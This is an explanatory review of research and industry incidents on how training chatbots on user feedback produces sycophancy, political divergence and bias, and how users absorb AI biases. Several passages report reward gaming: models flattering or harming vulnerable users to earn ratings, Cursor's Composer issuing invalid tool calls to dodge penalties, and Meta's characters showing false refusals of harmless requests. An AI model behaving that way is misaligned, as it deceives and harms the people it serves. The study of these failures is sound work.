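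All of these users were language models told what to like. Williams and colleagues think a minority of real users could plausibly give such ratings, but they call the advice setting unrealistic. Because they chose settings where they expected harm, their results show that it can emerge, but not how often. Real ratings can be exploited too, which is why Meta's developers, in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), judged predicted thumbs-up unsuitable as a direct training target.

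### Later tests of the same settings

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were vulnerable, which both papers call "gameable". The researchers measured how much more harmful a model's answers were for these users than for the rest.

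Larger models did less harm in the therapy setting (the rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84) but more in the advice (+0.81) and political (+0.72) settings. The therapy prompt cast the model as a therapist and explicitly described the user's vulnerability. The advice prompt described an ordinary helpful chatbot, and the model had to infer from a message's tone that the user wanted validation. One model told a 23-year-old who was thinking of smoking to stay thin that they would be "a fool not to try".

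Eshuijs and colleagues then changed the advice setting step by step. Casting the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the link between larger models and greater harm. When they also stated the vulnerability explicitly and removed the differences in tone, the pattern came close to that of the therapy setting. Larger models seem to make better use of both cues that a user needs care and cues that reveal what the user wants to hear.

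The training method also affected whether models learned harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues kept the ten best and ten worst of 160 conversations in each round, so even a single, rare harmful answer could enter the training data if it was rated highly. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same prompt, so training could reinforce only what a model already said fairly often. With this method, earlier safety training offered some protection. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful in the therapy setting as the smallest chatbots, while 7-billion-parameter chatbots showed little or no such harm.

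Harmless answers could also earn high ratings. In the therapy and advice settings, asking the user a question raised the predicted satisfaction. Whether a model learned to earn high ratings through harmful answers depended on its earlier training and on the prompt.

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for damage outside the setting where the feedback arose. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on highly rated therapy conversations with simulated users, then tested it for deception in unrelated situations. When none of the users had harmful leanings, the model deceived in 27.9% of test cases. The rate was 30.5% with 10% such users, 28.8% with 20%, and 36.5% with 100%. The increase at 10% is too small, and the rates too uneven, to show much, but the increase at 100% is better evidence that the effects can spread.

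### Audiences that pull models apart

The ratings in all of these experiments were flawed. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, studied the majority route with ratings that merely reflected political opinion. They trained two copies of the same model on feedback from two audiences, one 90% Democratic and 10% Republican and the other the reverse.

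The feedback was synthetic. For each of 500 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys, the model wrote eight candidate answers. The researchers then drew 50 artificial users per question from the audience. Each user preferred the candidate whose position had the most support in that user's party and rejected the one with the least. An artificial Democrat therefore always chose the most popular Democratic position among the candidates, even if real Democrats were split 55 to 45, which makes the feedback much more consistent than real feedback would be.

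Averaged over five complete repetitions, the two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave different answers to 40.9% of 160 questions that neither copy had trained on. The rate was 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In every repetition, for all three families, the copy with the Democratic audience gave more Democratic answers on average. With fewer passes through the data and smaller adjustments, the copies of Qwen differed on only 3.1% of questions and those of Mistral on 3.8%.

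Some of the difference may be chance, because two copies trained on the same audience would also disagree now and then, and Törnberg and colleagues didn't train such pairs. The consistent political direction is harder to explain by chance. For Qwen, the gap also carried over to whole subjects that the researchers had left out of the training data, such as foreign policy, but this happened less reliably for the other two model families.

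Two further tests used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. One varied the number of raters per question. The other tested what Törnberg and colleagues call pooling, in which raters from the general population replace part of each audience.

| Test | Raters per question | Share of raters from the general population | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| More raters | 10 | 0% | 20.6% |
| More raters | 20 | 0% | 26.9% |
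| More raters | 50 | 0% | 32.9% |
| Pooling | 20 | 0% | 31.9% |
| Pooling | 20 | 25% | 21.3% |
| Pooling | 20 | 50% | 16.9% |
| Pooling | 20 | 75% | 10.0% |
| Pooling | 20 | 100% | 3.8% |

Each row is a single run. The two rows with 20 raters and no pooling differ only in their random seed, and their results are five points apart. The increases from adding raters are only slightly larger than that, so they are suggestive at best. The fall from 31.9% to 3.8% is far too large to dismiss as variation between seeds.

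### Can the gap between audiences feed itself?

The training experiments test how an audience influences a model. To study how models influence their audiences, Törnberg and colleagues drew on an earlier experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose among AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money.

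They combined the two in an agent-based model, a simulation in which many individuals follow simple rules. It has 5,000 users and four AI models, all with positions on a political scale from −1 to 1. At each step, users tend to choose a model close to their own views. A model at position *z* whose audience gives feedback averaging *f* then moves to

*z* + η(*f* − *z*) − λ*z*,

where η is its responsiveness to feedback and λ is a pull towards the neutral centre. If the audience stayed the same, the model would settle at *f* × η/(η + λ). With the main values, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, that is 83% of the way from the centre to its audience's average view. Raising λ to 0.05 reduces it to 50%.

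The audience changes, however. A model that starts slightly to the left attracts more left-leaning users, whose feedback moves it further left. This is the sampling loop from the table of five types, running in several competing systems at once. Small initial differences among the four models grew, and the models nearly always kept their original order. When the simulation shuffled the feedback so that models no longer learned from their own audiences, the separation largely disappeared.

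Growth occurred only if users cared enough about political fit and models responded strongly enough to feedback. The main simulation set users' sensitivity near the top of the range that the human experiment supports. No one has tested whether people would notice the differences between the two trained copies and choose between them accordingly.

### What pooling leaves in place

Pooling makes competing models more alike, but they then share the leaning of the combined population, and training can exaggerate it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the same surveys to build training sets in which the share of answers typical of one group, such as Democrats, ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. They trained three models using five sequences of methods. On questions that the training data covered, all five sequences produced models more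 lopsided than the data. On other questions, the models shifted in the same direction, but less.

Correcting such a preference afterwards proved harder than creating it. Liu and colleagues took models that already favoured one party and trained them further on evenly balanced data. Training on example answers restored the balance, but training on comparisons between a preferred and a rejected answer, the method Törnberg and colleagues used, barely changed the models' preference. With that method, strongly partisan models became balanced only when the opposing party had a clear majority in the data. The data were survey answers, not live feedback, but the result is relevant to entrenchment because removing the original imbalance from the data may not remove it from the model.

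Pooling feedback from all users also doesn't stop a model from learning to treat a minority differently. Williams and colleagues trained one model on feedback from both the vulnerable 2% of users and the other 98%, and it learned to distinguish the two groups. Törnberg and colleagues found a milder, political version of this effect. They trained each model on an equal mixture of Democratic and Republican preferences, with each user's party stated in the prompt. Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19–24% of new questions, and Qwen to only 3–4%. These figures are exploratory because there was only one run per model. If such behaviour is common, a shared model could look balanced on average while telling each side what it wants to hear.

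### How much sycophancy comes from feedback?

Simulated users prefer what researchers instruct them to prefer, so the experiments do not show how strongly real people reward agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets recording which of several answers a person preferred. They graded every answer on how much it endorsed what the user had said.

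In most comparisons, the answers endorsed the user equally. In the rest, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in two of the collections and 52% in the third, which is close to the small tilt in the example of the two phrasings. But the preference was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When users made unjustified moral claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, still favoured the agreeable answer by 23 points. For the same kind of claim, people in the third collection, Community Alignment, which sampled five countries to capture diverse values, slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The size and direction of the preference depend on who gives the feedback and what they think they are judging.

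Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an automated judge rather than on these judgements. The judge scored answers for 20 qualities, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with judges that scored for these qualities than with judges that scored for the opposite ones. The researchers had picked the 20 qualities because they were likely to favour sycophancy, and among qualities chosen at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it. Here the pressure towards sycophancy came from the developer's side, through the wording of the judge's instructions.

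Personalisation had a larger effect and needed no training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages from fictional users, most of which make claims that an assistant ought to question, and gave them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The models adjusted to the particular person, as they do in the minority route, but here the cue was in the prompt and the models were already disposed to use it.

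Some of that disposition may predate any preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. They measured three kinds of sycophancy: abandoning a correct answer, echoing a political or philosophical opinion, and flattering a user who asks for personal advice. After the models had trained on example answers, but before they had trained on preferences, their scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase after the example stage came after preference training, when OLMo 3's rate of echoing opinions rose from 82% to 94% in a final stage that rewards answers a program can check.

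Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, also found the behaviour in every version trained to be an assistant. But the raw models they tested, which had not yet had that training, rarely gave up an answer when a user objected, whereas those tested by Yang and colleagues abandoned 59% to 78% of their correct answers.

Both studies weaken the claim that human preferences are the main origin of sycophancy. They don't contradict the experiments on feedback loops, because the models tested had gone through a fixed sequence of training stages rather than repeated rounds of training on their own users' reactions. A loop can amplify only behavior that a model already produces at least occasionally, and a model that flatters people before it has any users already produces flattery for the loop to amplify.

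## What has happened in real products that learn from their users?

Several products have reportedly changed for the worse while learning from their users. Most of the accounts come from the companies themselves, and they are more specific about what went wrong than about how much users' feedback contributed.

### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot with the persona of a young American woman. Tay was meant to learn more about language the more people chatted with it (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). eWEEK reported that within hours it was repeating racially and politically charged messages and then producing its own. Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets by the time Microsoft suspended the account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Two days after the launch, Microsoft confirmed that Tay was offline and apologised.

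Peter Lee, the company's head of research, attributed the episode to a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" but accepted "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". He thus treated foreseeing abuse as the company's duty, even though he saw users as the cause.

Lee didn't explain how the attack worked. PCWorld described a common belief that users told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay repeated their phrases and added them to its vocabulary. Repetition alone requires no learning, and Lee didn't say in his apology how many of the offensive tweets came from repetition and how many from learning. Tay is therefore weak evidence about feedback loops. The fault was at least easy to find, because anyone could read the tweets.

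### The GPT-4o update

The ratings OpenAI used in the spring of 2025 came from ordinary ChatGPT users who had no shared plan. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of rewards, including rewards for correctness, safety and users' approval. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an "early assessment" published on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the changes may together have made the model more sycophantic. It believed they had weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

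A calculation with invented numbers shows how changes that are harmless one at a time can do this in combination. Suppose that the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and that each of two new rewards scores the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If the developer adds one new reward with a quarter of the total weight, the candid answer still wins, by

0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075.

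If the developer adds both, each with a quarter of the weight, the flattering answer wins by

0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05.

Separate tests of the two rewards would not have revealed the problem.

OpenAI's checks before the release mostly gave good results. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) of *The New York Times* draw on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees and report that engineers had built many candidate versions. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back each day. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone objected that HH seemed too eager to keep the conversation going and too lavish in its praise, and opened a discussion channel about its sycophancy.

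OpenAI's own account of these objections is milder. It says some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off but were more concerned about its tone and style, and that they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy. None of OpenAI's release evaluations tracked sycophancy either, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against users' approval and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

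The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault, because a model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings tends to do well in a test that counts them.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one of them mockingly asked about a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT said it "has potential". Other reports were more serious. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a case in which ChatGPT congratulated a user on speaking their truth after they said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

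The complaints seem to contradict the A/B test, in which users had liked HH. One possible reason is that users give a thumbs-up to a single answer, and flattery becomes grating only when it happens every time. OpenAI first gave a similar explanation, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The people who complain in public may also differ from those who rate answers.

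How much the thumbs data contributed is still uncertain. OpenAI's accounts include no comparison with the same update trained without the new reward, and they don't give the reward's weight. The system prompt may also have contributed, since Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as writing that the update launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries were more definite, saying that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

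It is also unclear whether the feedback loop ran more than once. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which includes the March version the company had just restored. If OpenAI trained HH on users' ratings of that version's flattering replies, the March update helped to produce the April one. The company has not disclosed when it collected the data.

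Restoring the March version removed only what the last update had added. OpenAI kept that version because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones, so hundreds of millions of people kept using a somewhat sycophantic model. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Even if OpenAI had stopped training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' taste for agreement could have influenced the product through targets like this one.

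OpenAI wrote that user feedback was critical to its decisions but that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". It did not blame its users. Microsoft could point to people who had misused Tay, but the users who liked HH had used the feedback buttons as intended. OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results are good, and to add tests for sycophancy. By July 2025, according to Georgetown Law, it had published no technical details of its fixes and had arranged no independent verification. By November, it faced five wrongful-death lawsuits over ChatGPT.

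### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

OpenAI's account covers one update, while *CharacterFlywheel* covers 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more over the following months.

The stated goal was engagement. Meta compared each release with its predecessor in a week-long A/B test and measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity among people who used the characters.

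The reward came mainly from a model trained on annotators' comparisons of pairs of replies, rather than from users. Users' conversations served as prompts, and data on their behaviour trained additional models to predict reactions, such as whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Those two predictions helped select the best of several candidate replies, and the selected replies became training examples.

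The table shows the eight public releases. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a reward model rated the new version's reply above the previous version's. Meta calculated it separately for public conversations and for internal ones, in which contractors and specialists tested the characters.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
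|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Breadth and depth each rose in seven of the eight releases, but both rose together in only six, not seven as Meta reports in its summary. Breadth fell slightly in version 8, well within the margin of error, and depth fell in version 12.

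Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic but the worst results with actual users. According to Meta, training had pushed the model towards kinds of replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. Wolf and colleagues had studied the same failure with simulated raters.

After this, Meta adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. It reports that versions 13 to 15 followed the rule and did well. But version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and had the largest gain in breadth of all the releases. Version 11 had also exceeded 65%, and had the second-largest gain. The difference between the two win rates distinguishes version 12 much better, at 27 points against no more than 11 in any other release. Meta also treats a large difference as a warning sign, but a single failure is very little evidence for setting either threshold.

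### What was wrong with the signals

In a small study, Meta's researchers found four flaws in the user signals. Two concern timing. Users often gave no reaction to a clarifying question but rewarded the concrete answer that came later, so models that predicted thumbs-up favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases like "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. This pattern led Han and colleagues' model to say goodbye more often. *CharacterFlywheel* likens it to the sycophancy at OpenAI, but the resemblance is only partial, because a user who gives a thumbs-up to "good night" may have enjoyed the conversation before it, whereas the users in OpenAI's trial apparently liked the flattering model itself.

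The other two flaws come from the context of a reply. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images, so a model can predict ratings well by recognising the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply. The models also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in the previous turn. Most of this context cancels out when a model ranks several replies to the same message, because it is identical for all of them. But the model has still learned less about good replies than its accuracy suggests.

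A bias can also pass from one version of a model to the next without any rating. Conversations with real users contain the replies of earlier versions, and a language model tends to imitate the style of the conversation it is continuing. Meta tested this by removing every emoji from the text that the reward model scored, so that emojis could not directly raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers concluded that the model had picked up the habit from the conversation history and amplified it. But they report no run in which they also removed emojis from the history, so the rise may instead have come from the reward model preferring a chatty tone that tends to come with emojis.

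A more serious bias affected Hindi speakers. The characters often answered them in English or added unrequested translations, partly because the reward model favoured English replies to Hindi messages. Meta collected more comparisons to correct the reward model and built training data from failures it found in live traffic. On a set of difficult test cases, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

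The share of Hindi messages that Meta's characters answered in the right language rose from 62% in version 13 to 86% in version 15. For Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, it rose from 45% to 87%. Meta gives no figures for the five public releases before version 13, so the bias may have lasted for months before anyone measured it. Meta also doesn't show that users' behaviour caused the bias, since the main reward model learned from annotators. A sampling loop could still have made the bias worse if Hindi speakers stopped using the characters.

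### Two disclosures from 2026

Cursor's programming model, Composer, developed two faults because of how the company converted users' interactions into rewards. One involved tool calls, the structured instructions to other software that Composer uses to read files and run commands. Cursor at first discarded examples with an invalid tool call. Jackson and colleagues report that the model learned to issue an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

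The second fault involved clarifying questions. A bad edit to the user's code lowered the reward, but a question did not, so Composer increasingly asked questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor saw in its monitoring that the edit rate was falling and changed the reward. Meta's thumbs data had the opposite bias, against clarifying questions. Neither bias is strong evidence of whether people want such questions, because both arose from which reactions the company recorded and when.

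The other disclosure concerns a loop that needed no user ratings. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT. The company later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 80 times as often per response there as elsewhere. The reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style had tended to give higher scores to answers with creature words.

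The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. Some of the model's outputs then became examples for later training, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had a Nerdy setting, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them in its coding tool. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model reserved its harmful behaviour for the users who rewarded it. The goblin habit shows that behaviour rewarded in a small fraction of cases can also become part of a model's default.

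### Biases that no one measured

The public noticed the faults of Tay and the GPT-4o update within days. Outsiders learned about Meta's version 12 about 15 months after its release, when the company published its paper. Whether anyone notices a gradual change of this kind depends largely on what the developer chooses to measure.

*CharacterFlywheel* describes its process as self-correcting because faults that appeared in one version usually disappeared within a few more. False refusals, in which the model declines a harmless request, fit that description. In internal conversations, they rose from 17% in version 4 to 29% in version 5, and were back to 17% by version 10, three and a half months later. The evidence on emojis is weaker. Meta describes a spike in versions 11 and 12 followed by a return to normal, but its detailed results show emojis in only 16–17% of replies in those versions,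 down from 20% in version 10, and give no figures for the last three versions.

Meta's staff made the corrections by changing the annotators' guidelines or the training data when they saw a metric get worse. This process can correct a fault that someone measures or one that reduces engagement, but a bias that users enjoy may go unmeasured and may not reduce engagement. Meta tracked refusals, formatting, preachiness, positive tone and obedience to a character's instructions, but its list of measures does not include sycophancy or stereotypes. It checked factual knowledge mainly with exam-style tests.

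Some of these measures could even make a drift towards sycophancy look like progress. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, which Meta counts as an improvement. It may well have been one, but a model that had begun to flatter its users could have produced the same figures, and none of the other measures listed would have shown the difference.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make a model's tricks easier to detect, because people with work to do are harder to satisfy than a simulated test. Their A/B tests of an improved Composer are consistent with this. Edits survived in the user's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But programmers soon find out whether code works, while someone who asks for relationship advice may never find out whether it was good.

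Companies also don't always know which trait to check, even when it is easy to recognise and count. OpenAI first counted its model's mentions of goblins because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few such mentions asked colleagues to include them in the investigation.

Harm that users welcome at the time is harder to detect. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. They found severe potential for this in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but it was more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports that users may rate such conversations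 favourably at the time. The study measured risk, not actual harm, and the reported findings don't show that training on user feedback caused that risk. They do suggest that more such feedback might not remove it. The Decoder reports that even a preference model Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes chose a reply with this potential when one without it was available.

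## Do users change too, so that their feedback stops correcting the system?

Users' ratings can correct a chatbot only if their judgement is independent of it. Suppose 60 out of 100 users know an answer is wrong and mark it down, while the other 40 approve. The next version should then give that answer less often. But if 15 of the 60 come to believe the answer after reading it repeatedly, approvals outnumber disapprovals 55 to 45 and training reinforces the mistake. A small preference can compound without any change in opinion, as with the two phrasings. If the outputs also change users' opinions, a loop can entrench an error that most users would at first have rejected.

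### How people pick up a system's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people. In one, 50 participants each saw 100 groups of 12 faces for half a second per group and judged whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

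The network exaggerated the tilt because people's answers were inconsistent, which made the more common label the safer guess, as with the photo tags for doctors and nurses. A network trained on correct labels with a 3% tilt kept the tilt at 3%. Another network, trained on random labels that were 53% "more sad", answered "more sad" every time.

Fifty new participants first did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For the next 300 groups of faces, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. When the network disagreed, they switched 33% of the time. The share of "more sad" among their initial answers also rose, from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for that group, so they had learned the bias and were not just deferring to the network.

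Answers from other people had no such effect, partly because they were less biased than the network's. The label also mattered. The share of "more sad" answers rose only to 55% both when the researchers presented the network's answers as another person's and when they presented human answers as an AI's. The researchers didn't complete the loop by training a second network on the participants' altered judgements.

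Another experiment, with 120 people, tested whether a system could give people a new bias. Participants estimated what share of moving dots was travelling to the right. An algorithm that overestimated the share by 25 percentage points on average raised participants' estimates by 2 points, and by about 5 in a longer follow-up. An algorithm that was always right reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large. People who don't notice a system's influence can't correct for it when they rate its next answer.

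Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. White men appeared in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After viewing some of these pictures, participants picked a white man as the likeliest financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

Such effects can continue after the system stops helping, though how long they last is unknown. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to classify fictional tissue samples, first 60 with advice from a system that made systematic errors and then 25 alone. Participants who knew the system was wrong 20% of the time picked up less of its bias than those who knew it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. But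 in the last of the three experiments, participants with AI advice made more errors than those who worked without it, even if they had been warned.

A bias seems to spread most easily to people who already share it. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people chose character traits that fitted strangers' faces. AI advice that matched gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped. Advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the bias, but influenced participants less. A system that learned its bias from its users will tend to give them advice they are already inclined to accept.

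### Following biased advice in hiring

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied 528 people who screened job applicants with advice from a simulated AI. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, all with similarly strong CVs, and the fifth was unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

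| AI's advice | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants' chance of choosing mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| No white candidates | 0% | 9% |

The moderate bias was realistic, since Wilson and colleagues based it on how three language models had ranked CVs. Participants matched it almost exactly. According to Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, participants in this experiment pushed back only when the bias was extreme. Even then they pushed back very little, favouring the one group the AI recommended 85% to 91% of the time, depending on the type of job and the direction of the bias. The advice still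 influenced participants who rated it as poor.

Unlike the experiment with faces, this one measured choices that people made while they could see the advice, so they may not have changed their minds at all. A feedback loop can still form if an employer retrains its software on recruiters' choices, because every choice that followed the advice then counts as evidence that the advice was good. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that biased decisions do return to the training data in this way. Wilson and colleagues didn't test that step, since they trained no model on the participants' choices.

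### Counting the same opinion twice

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of how an entire population could lose its independent judgement. They call the outcome lock-in, a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent.

The cause is double counting. Suppose Ana guesses that a bridge is 70 metres long and tells a chatbot that learns from its users. Later the chatbot tells her the bridge is about 70 metres long. She takes this as a second opinion and becomes more certain, although it is partly her own guess coming back to her. The chatbot then learns from her greater certainty as if she had measured the bridge.

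Some evidence suggests that people make a related mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes research by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz on radiologists who received an AI's assessment of X-rays. A model of how the radiologists revised their beliefs fitted the data better than several alternatives once it assumed that they ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own.

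In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each person makes a new, imprecise measurement. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs and announces the result, which people then combine with their own measurements. More confident beliefs get more weight, but each side can discount the other's confidence. *L*₁ is the AI's trust in each person, and *L*₂ is each person's trust in the AI. A value of 1 means counting the stated confidence in full, and 0.1 means counting a tenth of it.

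Suppose that each person starts with one unit of confidence. The AI adds up the discounted beliefs and has (*N* − 1) × *L*₁ units. Each person discounts the AI's belief in turn, and so gets back

(*N* − 1) × *L*₁ × *L*₂

units. If this product is less than 1, the echo of old opinions fades and new measurements lead the group to the truth. If it is greater than 1, the echo grows exponentially, while new measurements add confidence only at a steady rate. Errors in the earliest measurements then outweigh everything that people learn later. Qiu and colleagues proved that in this case the group has no chance of converging on the truth.

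With *N* = 101 and trust of 0.1 each way, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly the threshold. At that point the group still approaches the truth but becomes overconfident on the way. If trust is 0.11 each way, the product is 1.21 and the group locks in, while at 0.09 the product is 0.81 and the group avoids lock-in.

By the same arithmetic, lock-in among a million users would require them to trust the AI, and the AI to trust them, at a level only slightly above 0.001. But Qiu and colleagues warn that trust tends to fall as groups grow. They suggest that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private conversation with five friends. This discount can completely cancel out the effect of numbers. If the AI gives all its users together the weight of one fully trusted person, *L*₁ is 1/(*N* − 1) and the product is *L*₂. The group then locks in only if people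 trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

The theorem also gives no estimate of how wrong the group will be. In the model, the final error is a weighted average of many people's early errors, which would largely cancel out in a big group if they were independent. Shared misconceptions would not cancel out, but the model doesn't include any.

Trust may also depend on how the system behaves. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic answers increased users' trust in and dependence on AI. If training on user feedback makes a chatbot more sycophantic, the training could therefore raise *L*₂ and bring the group closer to the threshold.

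### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 agents, each given an opinion on a question from r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit. The same model played an authority that read all 100 opinions and broadcast a combined view. The agents then revised their opinions under instructions about how far to trust the authority.

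On all four questions, the agents' opinions converged at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. One question was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. On that question, the agents began in two opposing camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds they clustered around 0.9.

The agents' convergence is unsurprising, since they all consulted the same source and received no new evidence. Their shift to an extreme is more interesting, because an authority that simply averaged their opinions would have kept the group near the middle. But the shift may reflect how GPT-4.1-Nano summarises and revises opinions more than how people do.

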